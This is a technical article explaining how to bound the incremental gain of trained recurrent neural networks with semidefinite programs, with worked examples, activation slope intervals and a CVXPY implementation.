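# Semidefinite upper bounds on the incremental gain of trained recurrent networks

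## What the incremental gain of a recurrent network measures

The incremental gain of a recurrent neural network is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input sequence. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a series of sensor readings or the words of a sentence in numerical form, one element at a time. At each step it updates an internal vector called the hidden state. This state carries the influence of past inputs forward, so a small disturbance at one moment can affect every later output, and ordinary training puts no limit on that effect.

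An upper bound on the gain holds for every pair of input sequences, however long they are. If the bound is 5, two input sequences 0.1 apart cannot produce outputs more than 0.5 apart. For a network with fixed weights, we can compute such a bound by solving a semidefinite program, which is a type of convex optimisation problem.

### The network as a linear system in a loop

The plain recurrent network has the equations

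x(t+1) = σ(W x(t) + U u(t) + b),  y(t) = C x(t).

Here u(t) is the input at step t, x(t) the hidden state and y(t) the output. The matrices W, U, C and the vector b are the trained weights. The activation σ is a scalar function that acts on each component of a vector separately. Common choices are tanh and the ReLU, max(0, v).

Everything nonlinear in these equations sits in σ. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this fact to split a network into a linear system, which has memory, and a bank of activations, which has none. The two parts form a feedback loop:

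x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t)

v(t) = C₁ x(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + b,  w(t) = σ(v(t))

y(t) = C₂ x(t) + D₂₁ w(t) + D₂₂ u(t)

The linear part produces v, the activations turn v into w, and w feeds back into the linear part. The plain network is the case B₁ = I, C₁ = W, D₁₂ = U and C₂ = C, with all other matrices zero. Setting B₁ = 0 and D₂₁ = 0 removes the activations and leaves a linear system. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) adds a term D₁₁ w(t) to v(t), so that activations can depend on one another within a single time step. If D₁₁ is strictly lower triangular, the network has several layers per step. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent architecture, does not fit the form directly because it multiplies signals with one another.

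### Defining the gain

The size of a sequence up to time T is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all its entries:

‖u‖_T = √(|u(0)|² + |u(1)|² + … + |u(T)|²),

where |·| is the usual Euclidean length of a vector. Now run the network twice, once from initial state a with input uᵃ and once from initial state b with input uᵇ. In the definition of Revay and colleagues, the network has an incremental gain bound of γ if, for all such pairs and for every T,

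‖yᵃ − yᵇ‖_T² ≤ γ² ‖uᵃ − uᵇ‖_T² + d(a, b).

The function d is never negative and is zero when a = b. It accounts for the different outputs that two runs from different states produce even when their inputs agree. It may depend on the two states but not on T. When the inputs are equal, the squared output differences therefore sum to at most d(a, b) over all time, so they converge to zero.

When the initial states are equal, d is zero, and taking square roots gives ‖yᵃ − yᵇ‖_T ≤ γ ‖uᵃ − uᵇ‖_T. The incremental gain is the smallest γ for which this holds. It is a Lipschitz constant, which for a function f is the smallest L such that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L |p − q| for all p and q. For a fixed T and initial state, the network is an ordinary function from the vector of stacked inputs u(0), …, u(T) to the vector of stacked outputs, and the ℓ2 norms of the sequences are the Euclidean lengths of these vectors.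 Let L_T be the Lipschitz constant of that function. If both inputs continue with the same further elements, the norm of the input difference stays the same and the norm of the output difference cannot shrink, so L_T never decreases as T increases. The incremental gain is the limit of L_T as T increases, in the worst case over initial states, and it is infinite if L_T grows without bound.

For example, suppose a single-neuron network has x(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 x(t) + u(t)), y(t) = x(t) and x(0) = 0. If both inputs stay near 1, the states stay positive and the ReLU leaves its argument unchanged, so differences between the two runs obey Δx(t+1) = 0.5 Δx(t) + Δu(t). The largest amplification is 1 for T = 1 and about 1.28 for T = 2, and it approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 as T grows. No other pair of inputs gives a larger amplification, because the ReLU never enlarges a difference. The incremental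 gain is therefore 2, although no pair of finite length attains it.

### Why a gain measured from zero is not enough

Control engineers more often use the ordinary gain, which compares the output with the input itself: the smallest γ with ‖y‖ ≤ γ ‖u‖ for all inputs. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (2024) allows a constant offset β on the right-hand side as well, which a network with biases will usually need. For a linear system that starts at rest the ordinary and the incremental gain coincide, because the difference of two solutions is again a solution. For a neural network they can lie arbitrarily far apart. Take a network with two neurons and no recurrence, started from the zero state:

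x₁(t+1) = max(0, u(t) − 1),  x₂(t+1) = max(0, u(t) − 1.1)

y(t) = 10 (x₁(t) − x₂(t))

The network's response is 0 for inputs up to 1, rises to 1 as the input goes from 1 to 1.1, and then stays at 1. The response is never more than 1/1.1 of the input, so the ordinary gain is about 0.91 and the network seems to damp every signal. But the inputs 1 and 1.1 differ by 0.1 while their responses differ by 1, an amplification of 10. If the rise ends at 1 + 1/k instead of 1.1, the incremental gain is k, while the ordinary gain stays below 1. Whether a disturbance can change a network's answer depends on how the responses to two nonzero inputs differ, which the ordinary gain doesn't measure. An incremental bound does imply an ordinary bound with an offset, because one of the two inputs can be set to zero.

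The distinction is as old as the input/output theory of nonlinear systems. According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021), George Zames noticed in his dissertation that the amplification of a nonlinear system generally depends on the input, and introduced the incremental gain to capture the worst case. *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (2022) dates this line of research to papers by Zames in 1960 and 1966 and by Irwin Sandberg in 1964, and names Desoer and Vidyasagar's 1975 textbook as its comprehensive treatment. For decades afterward, the field focused mainly on properties measured from the zero input. These are often sufficient for a controller that has to hold a machine at one operating point, but a trained network has no comparable reference input.

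### Contraction

A finite gain requires that the effect of a disturbance fade. The property that secures this is contraction, which Lohmiller and Slotine brought into nonlinear control in 1998. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, define it as follows: there are constants K > 0 and α between 0 and 1 (α < 1) such that any two state trajectories with the same input satisfy

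|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ K αᵗ |a − b|.

Whatever the input, the influence of the initial state shrinks at least exponentially.

Contraction is stronger than boundedness. The states of a tanh network always lie between −1 and 1, but Manchester and colleagues point out that trajectories within such an interval can be chaotic, with neighbouring ones rapidly moving apart. In nonlinear systems, contraction also differs from the classical stability of an equilibrium, which concerns only one solution, though the two notions agree in linear systems.

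Contraction bounds the incremental gain, which can be shown by changing one input sequence into the other one element at a time. Replacing u(k) shifts the next state of the plain network by at most ‖U‖ |Δu(k)|, because tanh and the ReLU never enlarge a difference. Here ‖U‖ is the spectral norm of U, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. By contraction, the shift then decays like K αᵗ. Summing the shifts gives an incremental gain of at most K ‖C‖ ‖U‖ / (1 − α). Without contraction, the sum may diverge. In the accumulator x(t+1) = max(0, x(t) + u(t)), with inputs that keep the state positive, a single disturbance never decays, so the amplification reaches √T after T steps.

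Conversely, a finite incremental gain does not guarantee stable trajectories. If C ignores some component of the state, that component may be unstable without affecting the gain. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* therefore assumes reachability and observability when it states that the two properties are equivalent. Roughly, this means that inputs can influence every part of the state and that every part can be inferred from the outputs.

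### Bounding the gain with norms

For a given network, K and α are unknown. The easiest guess to compute is K = 1 and α = ‖W‖. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network is contracting and its gain is at most ‖C‖ ‖U‖ / (1 − ‖W‖). This is the recurrent version of the standard estimate for feedforward networks, which multiplies the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. For the single neuron above, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is the neuron's exact gain.

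In more than one dimension, the formula can fail to give any bound. Let W have the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), a matrix that Manchester and colleagues use as an example of a stable linear system, and let U and C be identity matrices, with ReLU activations. The norm of W is about 2.06, so the formula gives no bound, although the network's incremental gain is about 4.56. Over ten steps, a difference between two states shrinks to at most 0.4 per cent of its original size, whereas multiplying norms suggests that it could grow by a factor of nearly 1,400.

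W most strongly stretches vectors that point almost along the second axis, and it sends them to the first axis, where the next application of W only halves them. A product of norms overestimates the gain because it assumes that each layer's output always points in the next layer's worst direction. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analyse this misalignment for feedforward networks. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant direction per matrix, their refined estimate is smaller than the product of norms by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five linear layers. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for, and the weights of real networks are not random. Still, misalignment is a bigger problem for recurrent networks than for others. Unrolling rewrites a recurrent network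 over N time steps as a feedforward network with N layers, so each extra time step adds a layer at which the estimate can lose accuracy.

### Why nobody computes the exact value

Scaman and Virmaux also prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with only two linear layers, by a reduction from minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. The difficulty comes from the number of regions of the input space on which the network is linear. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines one such region, and finding the steepest can mean searching through all of them.

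Computing even an estimate within a constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, according to earlier work cited in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own proofs concern networks with few inputs. Enumerating the regions of a network with ℓ layers, n neurons and d inputs takes time on the order of n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, and no algorithm does essentially better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

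These theorems about feedforward networks also apply to recurrent ones. A plain recurrent network with W = 0 applies a two-layer network to each input element separately, so its incremental gain is the Lipschitz constant of that network. A recurrent network can also implement a three-layer network by storing the first hidden layer in one block of its state and the second in another, with the output appearing two steps late. Unless P = NP, a fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must therefore overshoot the true gain of some ReLU networks by more than any factor fixed in advance. How far it overshoots on trained networks is an empirical question.

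### From slopes to semidefinite programs

Semidefinite bounds give up the exact shape of the activation and keep only its slope. A scalar function σ is slope-restricted on [0, 1] if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. For two arguments with difference Δv and function values with difference Δw, this says that Δw lies between 0 and Δv, or in a single inequality

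Δw (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

The slopes of tanh, the ReLU and the sigmoid all lie in [0, 1]. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4. Scaman and Virmaux had listed it as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times too large. GELU and Swish, which are common in newer architectures, have slopes both above 1 and below 0. The same paper gives their steepest slopes as about 1.13 and 1.1, and both functions decrease over part of their range.

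The smallest possible network shows how the inequality leads to a bound. Let y = c σ(a u), with fixed numbers a and c, and look for the smallest ρ such that Δy² ≤ ρ Δu² for every pair of inputs. Here Δy = c Δw and Δv = a Δu. Suppose there is a number λ ≥ 0 for which

c² Δw² − ρ Δu² + 2λ Δw (a Δu − Δw) ≤ 0

holds for all real values of Δu and Δw, including combinations that the network can never produce. For a real pair of inputs the term with λ is non-negative, by the slope restriction. The other two terms must then sum to zero or less, and that is the desired bound. The weight λ is called a multiplier.

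The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δu and Δw whose coefficients form a symmetric matrix with rows (−ρ, λa) and (λa, c² − 2λ). A symmetric matrix is negative semidefinite if its quadratic expression is never positive, and positive semidefinite if it is never negative. The unknowns ρ and λ appear in this matrix only to the first power and are never multiplied together. Requiring such a matrix to be semidefinite gives a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns, here ρ, subject to one or more LMIs.

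With two unknowns, the problem can still be solved by hand. The matrix is negative semidefinite if neither diagonal entry is positive and ρ (2λ − c²) ≥ λ² a². The smallest feasible ρ is a²c², at λ = c², so the bound on the gain is √ρ = |a| |c|. This bound is exact for tanh and the ReLU. Networks with hundreds of neurons need a numerical solver, but the feasible set is still convex, because if two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does their average. A solver for an SDP therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

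The bound covers every activation with admissible slopes, including ones the network does not use, so it can be loose. For example, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) equals u and has Lipschitz constant 1. The identity function is also slope-restricted on [0, 1], and replacing the ReLU with it makes the same weights compute 2u. A bound based only on the slopes therefore cannot be less than 2.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a method for feedforward networks of any depth, which they named LipSDP. The version with one multiplier per neuron is sound, but a variant with multipliers that couple different neurons rests on a faulty lemma. On networks with five hidden layers trained to recognise handwritten digits, the one-multiplier-per-neuron bounds were tighter than those of two competing methods.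 Fazlyab and colleagues also say that the true constants are very close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound. That norm is not always a lower bound for ReLU networks. In the example just given, it is 2 and the true constant is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound available in polynomial time, but far less scalable than the product of norms.

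LipSDP applied to an unrolled recurrent network certifies only one sequence length, and the optimization problem grows with every step. In 2020, Revay and colleagues addressed this with a storage function, a quadratic function of the difference between two hidden states that tracks how much past input differences can still contribute to future output differences. One inequality then covers a single time step, and summing it over all steps proves the gain bound for every length. They wanted to train networks that satisfy a prescribed bound, so they had to treat the weights as unknowns and rewrite the model to keep the inequality convex. When the weights are already fixed, this rewriting is unnecessary, and only the storage function, the multipliers and the bound remain to be found.

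## Setting up and solving the matrix inequality

A single matrix inequality gives an upper bound on the incremental gain of a plain network x(t+1) = σ(W x(t) + U u(t) + b), y(t) = C x(t) with trained weights. The argument compares two runs of the network over one time step, then sums over the steps. Manchester and colleagues develop the argument in the same order for a larger class of models.

### From one time step to every sequence length

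Let Δ stand for the difference between the two runs, so that Δx(t) = xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t), and likewise for the other signals. As before, v is the argument of the activations and w their result. Subtracting the equations of one run from those of the other gives

Δv(t) = W Δx(t) + U Δu(t),  Δx(t+1) = Δw(t),  Δy(t) = C Δx(t).

The bias cancels. Everything left is linear except the relation between Δv and Δw. For slopes in [0, 1], this relation satisfies Δwᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i. Multiplying each of these inequalities by a weight 2λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

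2 Δwᵀ Λ (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers λᵢ. The factor 2 only keeps halves out of the final matrix. Multipliers that couple different neurons would give the solver more freedom, but in general they are not valid for pairs of inputs.

The storage function is V(Δx) = Δxᵀ P Δx, with a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix P. The aim is to find a P for which every time step satisfies the dissipation inequality

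V(Δx(t+1)) − V(Δx(t)) ≤ γ² |Δu(t)|² − |Δy(t)|².

V works like an account balance. An input difference can pay in at most γ² |Δu|² at each step, and an output difference costs |Δy|². Summing from t = 0 to T makes all intermediate balances cancel:

‖Δy‖_T² ≤ γ² ‖Δu‖_T² + V(Δx(0)) − V(Δx(T+1)).

The final value of V is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. The remaining inequality is the definition of an incremental gain bound, with V(Δx(0)) as the initial-state term d. Since T was arbitrary, the bound holds for every sequence length.

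The dissipation inequality only has to hold for differences that the network can produce, and those are hard to describe. A stricter requirement is easier to check:

Δwᵀ P Δw − Δxᵀ P Δx + |C Δx|² − γ² |Δu|² + 2 Δwᵀ Λ (W Δx + U Δu − Δw) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx, Δw and Δu, whether or not the network can produce them. For a real pair of runs the term with Λ is non-negative, and the dissipation inequality follows. Control engineers call this step the S-procedure. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in the stacked vector (Δx, Δw, Δu), and collecting its coefficients gives the linear matrix inequality

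```
[ CᵀC − P    WᵀΛ        0    ]
[ ΛW         P − 2Λ     ΛU   ]   negative semidefinite.
[ 0          UᵀΛ       −γ²I  ]
```

The result is called the stationary bound because the same P and Λ apply at every time step. If W = 0, the smallest admissible P is CᵀC, and the rest of the matrix gives the LipSDP inequality of Fazlyab and colleagues for one hidden layer.

### Unknowns, size and the initial state

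Because the weights are fixed numbers, the matrix is affine in the unknowns P, Λ and γ², and a solver can minimise γ² directly instead of testing candidate values. The variable has to be γ² rather than γ because the matrix is not affine in γ. In the plain network, the matrix inequality already implies the sign conditions on P and Λ. The diagonal blocks of a negative semidefinite matrix are also negative semidefinite, so the upper left block gives P ⪰ CᵀC, and the middle block then gives 2λᵢ ≥ Pᵢᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

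For n hidden units and m inputs, the matrix has 2n + m rows. With 100 hidden units and 5 inputs, it has 205 rows and the problem has 5,151 unknowns, regardless of sequence length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, instead unroll the network over N time steps, which gives a matrix with mN + n(N + 1) rows. For the same network and N = 100, that is 10,600 rows, and each new sequence length requires a new program.

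The matrix P bounds the effect of errors in the initial state, although γ alone does not. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's further objection, that the framework of Revay and colleagues does not account for these errors, therefore holds only for γ on its own. If two runs have identical inputs but different initial states, their squared output differences sum to at most Δx(0)ᵀ P Δx(0). The program doesn't minimize this bound, so it may be pessimistic. If we also require γ²I − P to be positive semidefinite, which is another linear matrix inequality, then ‖Δy‖_T² ≤ γ² (‖Δu‖_T² + |Δx(0)|²), and γ bounds the effect of input errors and initial errors together.

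The bias does not appear in the matrix, so the bound holds for every choice of biases and stays valid if they change after training. This also means the bound must be large enough for the worst biases. For example, the bound of 2 is twice too large for the function max(0, u) − max(0, −u). If both ReLUs receive a bias of 1, the function becomes max(0, u + 1) − max(0, 1 − u). Both ReLUs are then active while u lies between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2, so the same bound is exact.

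Revay and colleagues point out that a strict inequality proves the network is contracting, in addition to bounding its gain. If the matrix is negative definite, V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step whenever the two inputs agree.

### One neuron by hand

Let the network have a single neuron with recurrent weight a, input weight b and output weight c, and let σ be tanh. P and Λ become numbers p and λ, and the matrix is

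```
[ c² − p    aλ        0  ]
[ aλ        p − 2λ    bλ ]
[ 0         bλ       −γ² ]
```

For p > c², maximising the quadratic expression over Δx and Δu leaves one condition on the coefficient of Δw²:

2λ − p ≥ a²λ²/(p − c²) + b²λ²/γ².

Dividing by λ² and rearranging gives

b²/γ² ≤ 2/λ − p/λ² − a²/(p − c²).

The smallest γ belongs to the largest possible right-hand side. As a function of 1/λ, the expression 2/λ − p/λ² has its peak at λ = p, where it equals 1/p. So the optimal multiplier coincides with the storage coefficient. The remaining function 1/p − a²/(p − c²) peaks at p = c²/(1 − |a|), provided |a| < 1, and its value there is (1 − |a|)²/c². The bound is therefore

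γ = |bc| / (1 − |a|).

If |a| is 1 or more, the right-hand side is never positive and no γ satisfies the inequality.

For a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the solution is p = λ = 5 and γ = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This is the true gain if the neuron has no bias. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so for two small inputs and a zero initial state the network behaves almost exactly like the linear system x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.5 u(t). A small constant disturbance δ gradually pushes the state of that system towards 2.5 δ, so the amplification approaches 2.5 over long sequences and the bound cannot be lowered. A bias would not change the result for a single neuron, because a constant input can cancel it. In a network with more neurons than inputs, constant inputs usually cannot cancel all the biases.

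The optimal matrix also shows which disturbance is worst. Its rows are (−4, 4, 0), (4, −5, 2.5) and (0, 2.5, −6.25), and its quadratic expression is zero for Δx = 2.5, Δw = 2.5 and Δu = 1. Since Δw is the next state difference, these values describe a constant input difference of 1 that keeps the states 2.5 apart. With a = −0.8 the bound is still 2.5, but the worst disturbance changes sign at every step.

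For two runs with the same input and initial states 1 apart, the initial-state term bounds the sum of squared output differences by p = 5. In the linear regime, the actual sum is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …, or about 2.8. Because 5 is less than γ² = 6.25, the bound γ = 2.5 already covers joint errors in input and initial state.

### Comparison with the norm formula

The scalar result has the same form as the estimate ‖C‖ ‖U‖ / (1 − ‖W‖), which follows from multiplying norms. With more neurons the two bounds can differ, but the semidefinite bound is never larger. When ‖W‖ < 1, choosing P and Λ both equal to ‖C‖²/(1 − ‖W‖) times the identity matrix satisfies the inequality with γ equal to the norm estimate, so the minimum γ over all P and Λ cannot exceed that estimate.

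The improvement can be the difference between some bound and none. For the two-neuron ReLU network whose matrix W has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), the formula fails, but the matrix inequality holds for

P = Λ = diag(2, 20.81) and γ² = 20.81,

up to rounding, which gives γ ≈ 4.56, the network's true gain. The storage function puts about ten times as much weight on the second coordinate, where a difference still has its one amplification ahead of it, as on the first.

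### Slope intervals of common activations

For a differentiable activation, the difference quotient between two points is the average of the derivative between them, so the slope interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of the derivative. For an activation with a kink, such as the ReLU, the slopes on either side of the kink are the ends of the interval.

| Activation | Slope interval |
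|---|---|
| tanh, ReLU, softplus | [0, 1] |
| leaky ReLU with leak ε between 0 and 1 | [ε, 1] |
| sigmoid | [0, 1/4] |
| GELU | [−0.13, 1.13] |
| Swish | [−0.10, 1.10] |

For GELU and Swish, the derivatives at v and −v add up to 1, so the lower end of the derivative's range is 1 minus the upper end. Rounding must widen this interval.

If the slopes lie in [0, β], the activation inequality becomes 2 Δwᵀ Λ (β Δv − Δw) ≥ 0, which replaces W by βW and U by βU in the matrix. Manchester and colleagues allude to this step when they write that all widely used activations satisfy the restriction to [0, 1], "possibly after rescaling". The rescaling matters a lot for the sigmoid, whose upper slope is 1/4. With this slope, the neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 1 has the bound 0.125/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.16. Using a slope of 1 instead gives 2.5, which is valid but sixteen times as large. With a = 2, the correct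 slope gives a bound of 0.25, while a slope of 1 gives none.

For GELU, by contrast, the slope range [0, 1] is too narrow, so a user who enters it gets a number that is not an upper bound. With the same weights, the correct bound is 1.13 · 0.5 / (1 − 1.13 · 0.8), or about 5.9, more than twice the 2.5 for tanh. A 13 per cent steeper slope raises the bound this much because it also multiplies the recurrent weight, which was already close to its limit.

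*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) defines the slope interval [α, β] with α ≥ 0, on the grounds that activations are gradients of convex functions. GELU and Swish are not, because they decrease over part of their range. The inequality (Δw − α Δv)(β Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 is nevertheless true for negative α as well. A substitution makes it unnecessary to rewrite the program for such cases. The function s(v) = (σ(v) − αv)/(β − α) has slopes in [0, 1], and σ(v) = αv + (β − α) s(v). Putting this into the network equation moves part of each activation into the linear system:

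x(t+1) = αW x(t) + (β − α) s(v(t)) + αU u(t) + αb.

For a leaky ReLU with leak 0.1, the linear part receives a tenth of W and U, and the activations keep the remaining nine tenths. Using the slope range [0, 1] for the leaky ReLU is also valid, but it ignores the minimum slope of 0.1 and can only raise the bound.

### Direct feedthrough and the general form

The substituted equation no longer has the plain form, because the old state and the input now reach the new state without passing through an activation. The general model of a linear system in a loop with activations allows for this. With the term D₁₁ w(t) included, its activations receive

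v(t) = C₁ x(t) + D₁₁ w(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + b.

The derivation stays the same, only with longer expressions for Δx(t+1), Δv and Δy. To collect the matrices of the state equation and the output equation, write F for the block row [A  B₁  B₂] and G for the block row [C₂  D₂₁  D₂₂]. The condition is that

```
            [ −P     C₁ᵀΛ                   0     ]
FᵀPF + GᵀG + [ ΛC₁    ΛD₁₁ + D₁₁ᵀΛ − 2Λ     ΛD₁₂  ]
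            [ 0      D₁₂ᵀΛ                 −γ²I   ]
```

be negative semidefinite, where P must be positive semidefinite and Λ diagonal with non-negative entries. Both requirements now have to go into the program explicitly. With q activations the matrix has n + q + m rows, and it is still affine in P, Λ and γ². A direct path D₂₂ from input to output sets a floor: the lower right block can only be negative semidefinite if γ is at least ‖D₂₂‖.

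If D₁₁ is strictly lower triangular, the activations can be computed one after another. For any other D₁₁, w(t) must solve an equation that might have no solution or several. The strict version of the inequality guarantees exactly one solution, because it implies the uniqueness condition that Revay and colleagues use for their recurrent equilibrium networks.

Without activations, the condition reduces to the bounded real lemma, a classical result in control theory that gives the exact gain of a stable linear system. The quadratic storage function and the summation over time do not loosen the bound in that case, so any looseness in the bound for a neural network comes from replacing the activations with their slope inequalities.

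Publications scale the condition differently. Revay and colleagues weight the output difference with 1/γ and the input difference with γ. Multiplying their inequality by γ and renaming γP and γΛ as P and Λ gives the form above. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses γ for the square of the gain bound, so its certified bound is √γ. Anyone reusing a formula or code should check its convention before quoting the result.

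A difference in time indexing, by contrast, does not change the bound. Many software libraries compute the output from the updated state, so that y(t) = C x(t+1). In the general form this means C₂ = 0 and D₂₁ = C. Replacing P by P − CᵀC then turns the condition into the one for the plain network.

### The procedure

The setup starts with the weight matrices W, U and C, followed by the slope interval of the activation. In PyTorch, W and U are the recurrent layer's `weight_hh_l0` and `weight_ih_l0`, and C is the weight matrix of the linear output layer. All bias vectors can be ignored.

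The choice of units matters because the ℓ2 norm sums squares over all channels. Suppose a network receives a temperature in kelvin, accurate to 0.5, and a pressure in pascal, accurate to 200. A typical measurement error then has length 200, almost all of it from the pressure. Dividing each input by its accuracy gives the two equal weight. To compensate, the first column of U must be multiplied by 0.5 and the second by 200. If an output error of 0.1 is just tolerable, C should be divided by 0.1. The resulting γ is an upper bound on the output error, measured in tolerances, per unit of scaled measurement error.

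Most networks work on standardised data, with the mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. The means cancel, as the biases do. If input i has accuracy rᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, column i of the trained matrix U must be multiplied by rᵢ/sᵢ. This is best done before solving, because although a common factor for all inputs only rescales γ, different factors change the optimisation problem, and the effect can be found only by solving again. Revay and colleagues extend the idea from channels to frequencies by placing linear filters before and after the network. When the weights are fixed, the filter states become additional components of x, and the general form covers the filters and network together. Such a weighting is useful if, for example, slow drifts in a sensor matter more than rapid noise.

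The rest is short. The following function uses CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation, and handles the plain network with slopes in [0, β]:

```python
import numpy as np, cvxpy as cp

def gain_bound(W, U, C, beta=1.0):
    W, U = beta * W, beta * U            # slopes in [0, beta]
    n, m = U.shape
    P = cp.Variable((n, n), symmetric=True)
    L = cp.diag(cp.Variable(n))          # one multiplier per neuron
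    g2 = cp.Variable()                   # gamma squared
    Z = np.zeros((n, m))
    M = cp.bmat([[C.T @ C - P, W.T @ L,    Z],
                 [L @ W,       P - 2 * L,  L @ U],
                 [Z.T,         U.T @ L,   -g2 * np.eye(m)]])
    problem = cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(g2), [M << 0])
    problem.solve()
    if problem.status != "optimal":
        return np.inf                    # no finite bound found
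    return float(np.sqrt(g2.value))
```

A new implementation should reproduce the bounds of 2.5 for the single tanh neuron and 4.56 for the two-neuron ReLU network. For any network with ‖W‖ < 1, its bound should not exceed the one from the norm formula, and doubling C should double the bound. Small deviations are normal because a numerical solver satisfies the inequality only up to a tolerance. A rigorous certificate has to account for that tolerance.

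### Stacked recurrent layers

Many recurrent networks have several layers, each of which receives the states of the layer below as its input. With two layers the equations are

x₁(t+1) = σ(W₁ x₁(t) + U₁ u(t) + b₁)

x₂(t+1) = σ(W₂ x₂(t) + U₂ x₁(t+1) + b₂),  y(t) = C x₂(t).

The upper layer uses the new state of the lower one within the same time step, which is what D₁₁ is for. Stack the two states into x and the two sets of activations into w. Then A, B₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂ are zero, B₁ is the identity, and

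```
C₁ = [ W₁  0  ]    D₁₁ = [ 0   0 ]    D₁₂ = [ U₁ ]    C₂ = [ 0  C ]
     [ 0   W₂ ]          [ U₂  0 ]          [ 0  ]
```

One inequality now covers the whole network. It has 2(n₁ + n₂) + m rows, and P may contain entries that link the two layers. Additional layers add blocks just below the diagonal of D₁₁. The inequality can also include feedforward layers before, between or after the recurrent ones, which add activations to w but nothing to x.

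The single inequality for the whole network never gives a larger bound than bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. The product is also a valid bound, since the output difference of the lower layer is the input difference of the upper one. Suppose the separate certificates are P₁, Λ₁ and γ₁ for the lower layer, with the updated state as its output, and P₂, Λ₂ and γ₂ for the upper. If the dissipation inequality of the lower layer is multiplied by γ₂² and added to that of the upper layer, the terms for the signal between the layers cancel, and the sum is a dissipation inequality for the whole network with gain γ₁γ₂. The product of the separate bounds therefore corresponds to one particular choice of P and Λ, with no link between the layers, and the solver may find a better one.

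How much the single inequality improves on the product of the layer bounds depends on whether the layers amplify the same disturbances. Let each layer have two tanh neurons without biases, and let U₁, U₂ and C be identity matrices, so that the network consists of two separate chains. In the lower layer, the first neuron has recurrent weight 0.8 and the second has none. In the upper layer, these weights are swapped. A neuron with recurrent weight 0.8 has gain 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so each layer on its own has gain 5, and the product is 25. But each chain contains only one neuron that amplifies, so the true gain is 5. The single inequality splits into one inequality for each chain and gives a bound of 5.

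Wang and colleagues measured a related loss on systems in which a feedforward network acts inside a feedback loop. Their equations also join a linear system to a bank of activations, with an additional uncertain component. They compared keeping all layers of the network in the matrix inequality with summarising the whole network by one Lipschitz bound. For a simulated spacecraft docking with another, the full inequality showed that the incremental gain from thrust disturbances to relative position and velocity was at most 1.15. The best of the single Lipschitz bounds gave 1.79, or 56 per cent more. On two synthetic systems with 20-layer networks, the same simplification raised the bound from 6.48 to 7.40 and from 7.76 to 9.82. These results confirm that a single number discards useful information even when it is computed by a good method. They give little evidence of how much is lost by multiplying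 the bounds of several recurrent layers, because they cover only three systems and the linear part stayed intact in each. The full inequality requires more computation, and the amount grows with the total number of neurons.

### Fixed weights and trainable weights

The inequality is easy to solve because W, U and C are known once the network is trained. During training they are unknown, so the blocks ΛW and ΛU contain products of unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. A similar difficulty arises for linear systems, which Manchester and colleagues illustrate with two matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each matrix defines a stable linear system, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and defines an unstable one, so the set of stable systems is not convex.

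To restore convexity, Revay and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the equation for v by Λ:

E x(t+1) = F x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t),  Λ v(t) = C̃ x(t) + D̃ u(t) + b.

C̃ and D̃ denote the products of weights and multipliers and are treated as single unknowns. The storage function becomes Δxᵀ Eᵀ P⁻¹ E Δx, which makes the condition nonconvex. Replacing EᵀP⁻¹E with E + Eᵀ − P, which is never larger and is affine in the unknowns, makes the condition jointly convex in the weights, the storage function, the multipliers and γ. After training, dividing by E and Λ recovers an ordinary network.

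Rewriting the inequality this way has no advantage when the network's weights are already fixed. Setting E = P makes the replacement exact, so every storage function that works in the direct inequality also works in the rewritten one. Every solution of the rewritten inequality also gives a storage function for the direct one. Both therefore have the same smallest γ, but the direct version has fewer unknowns.

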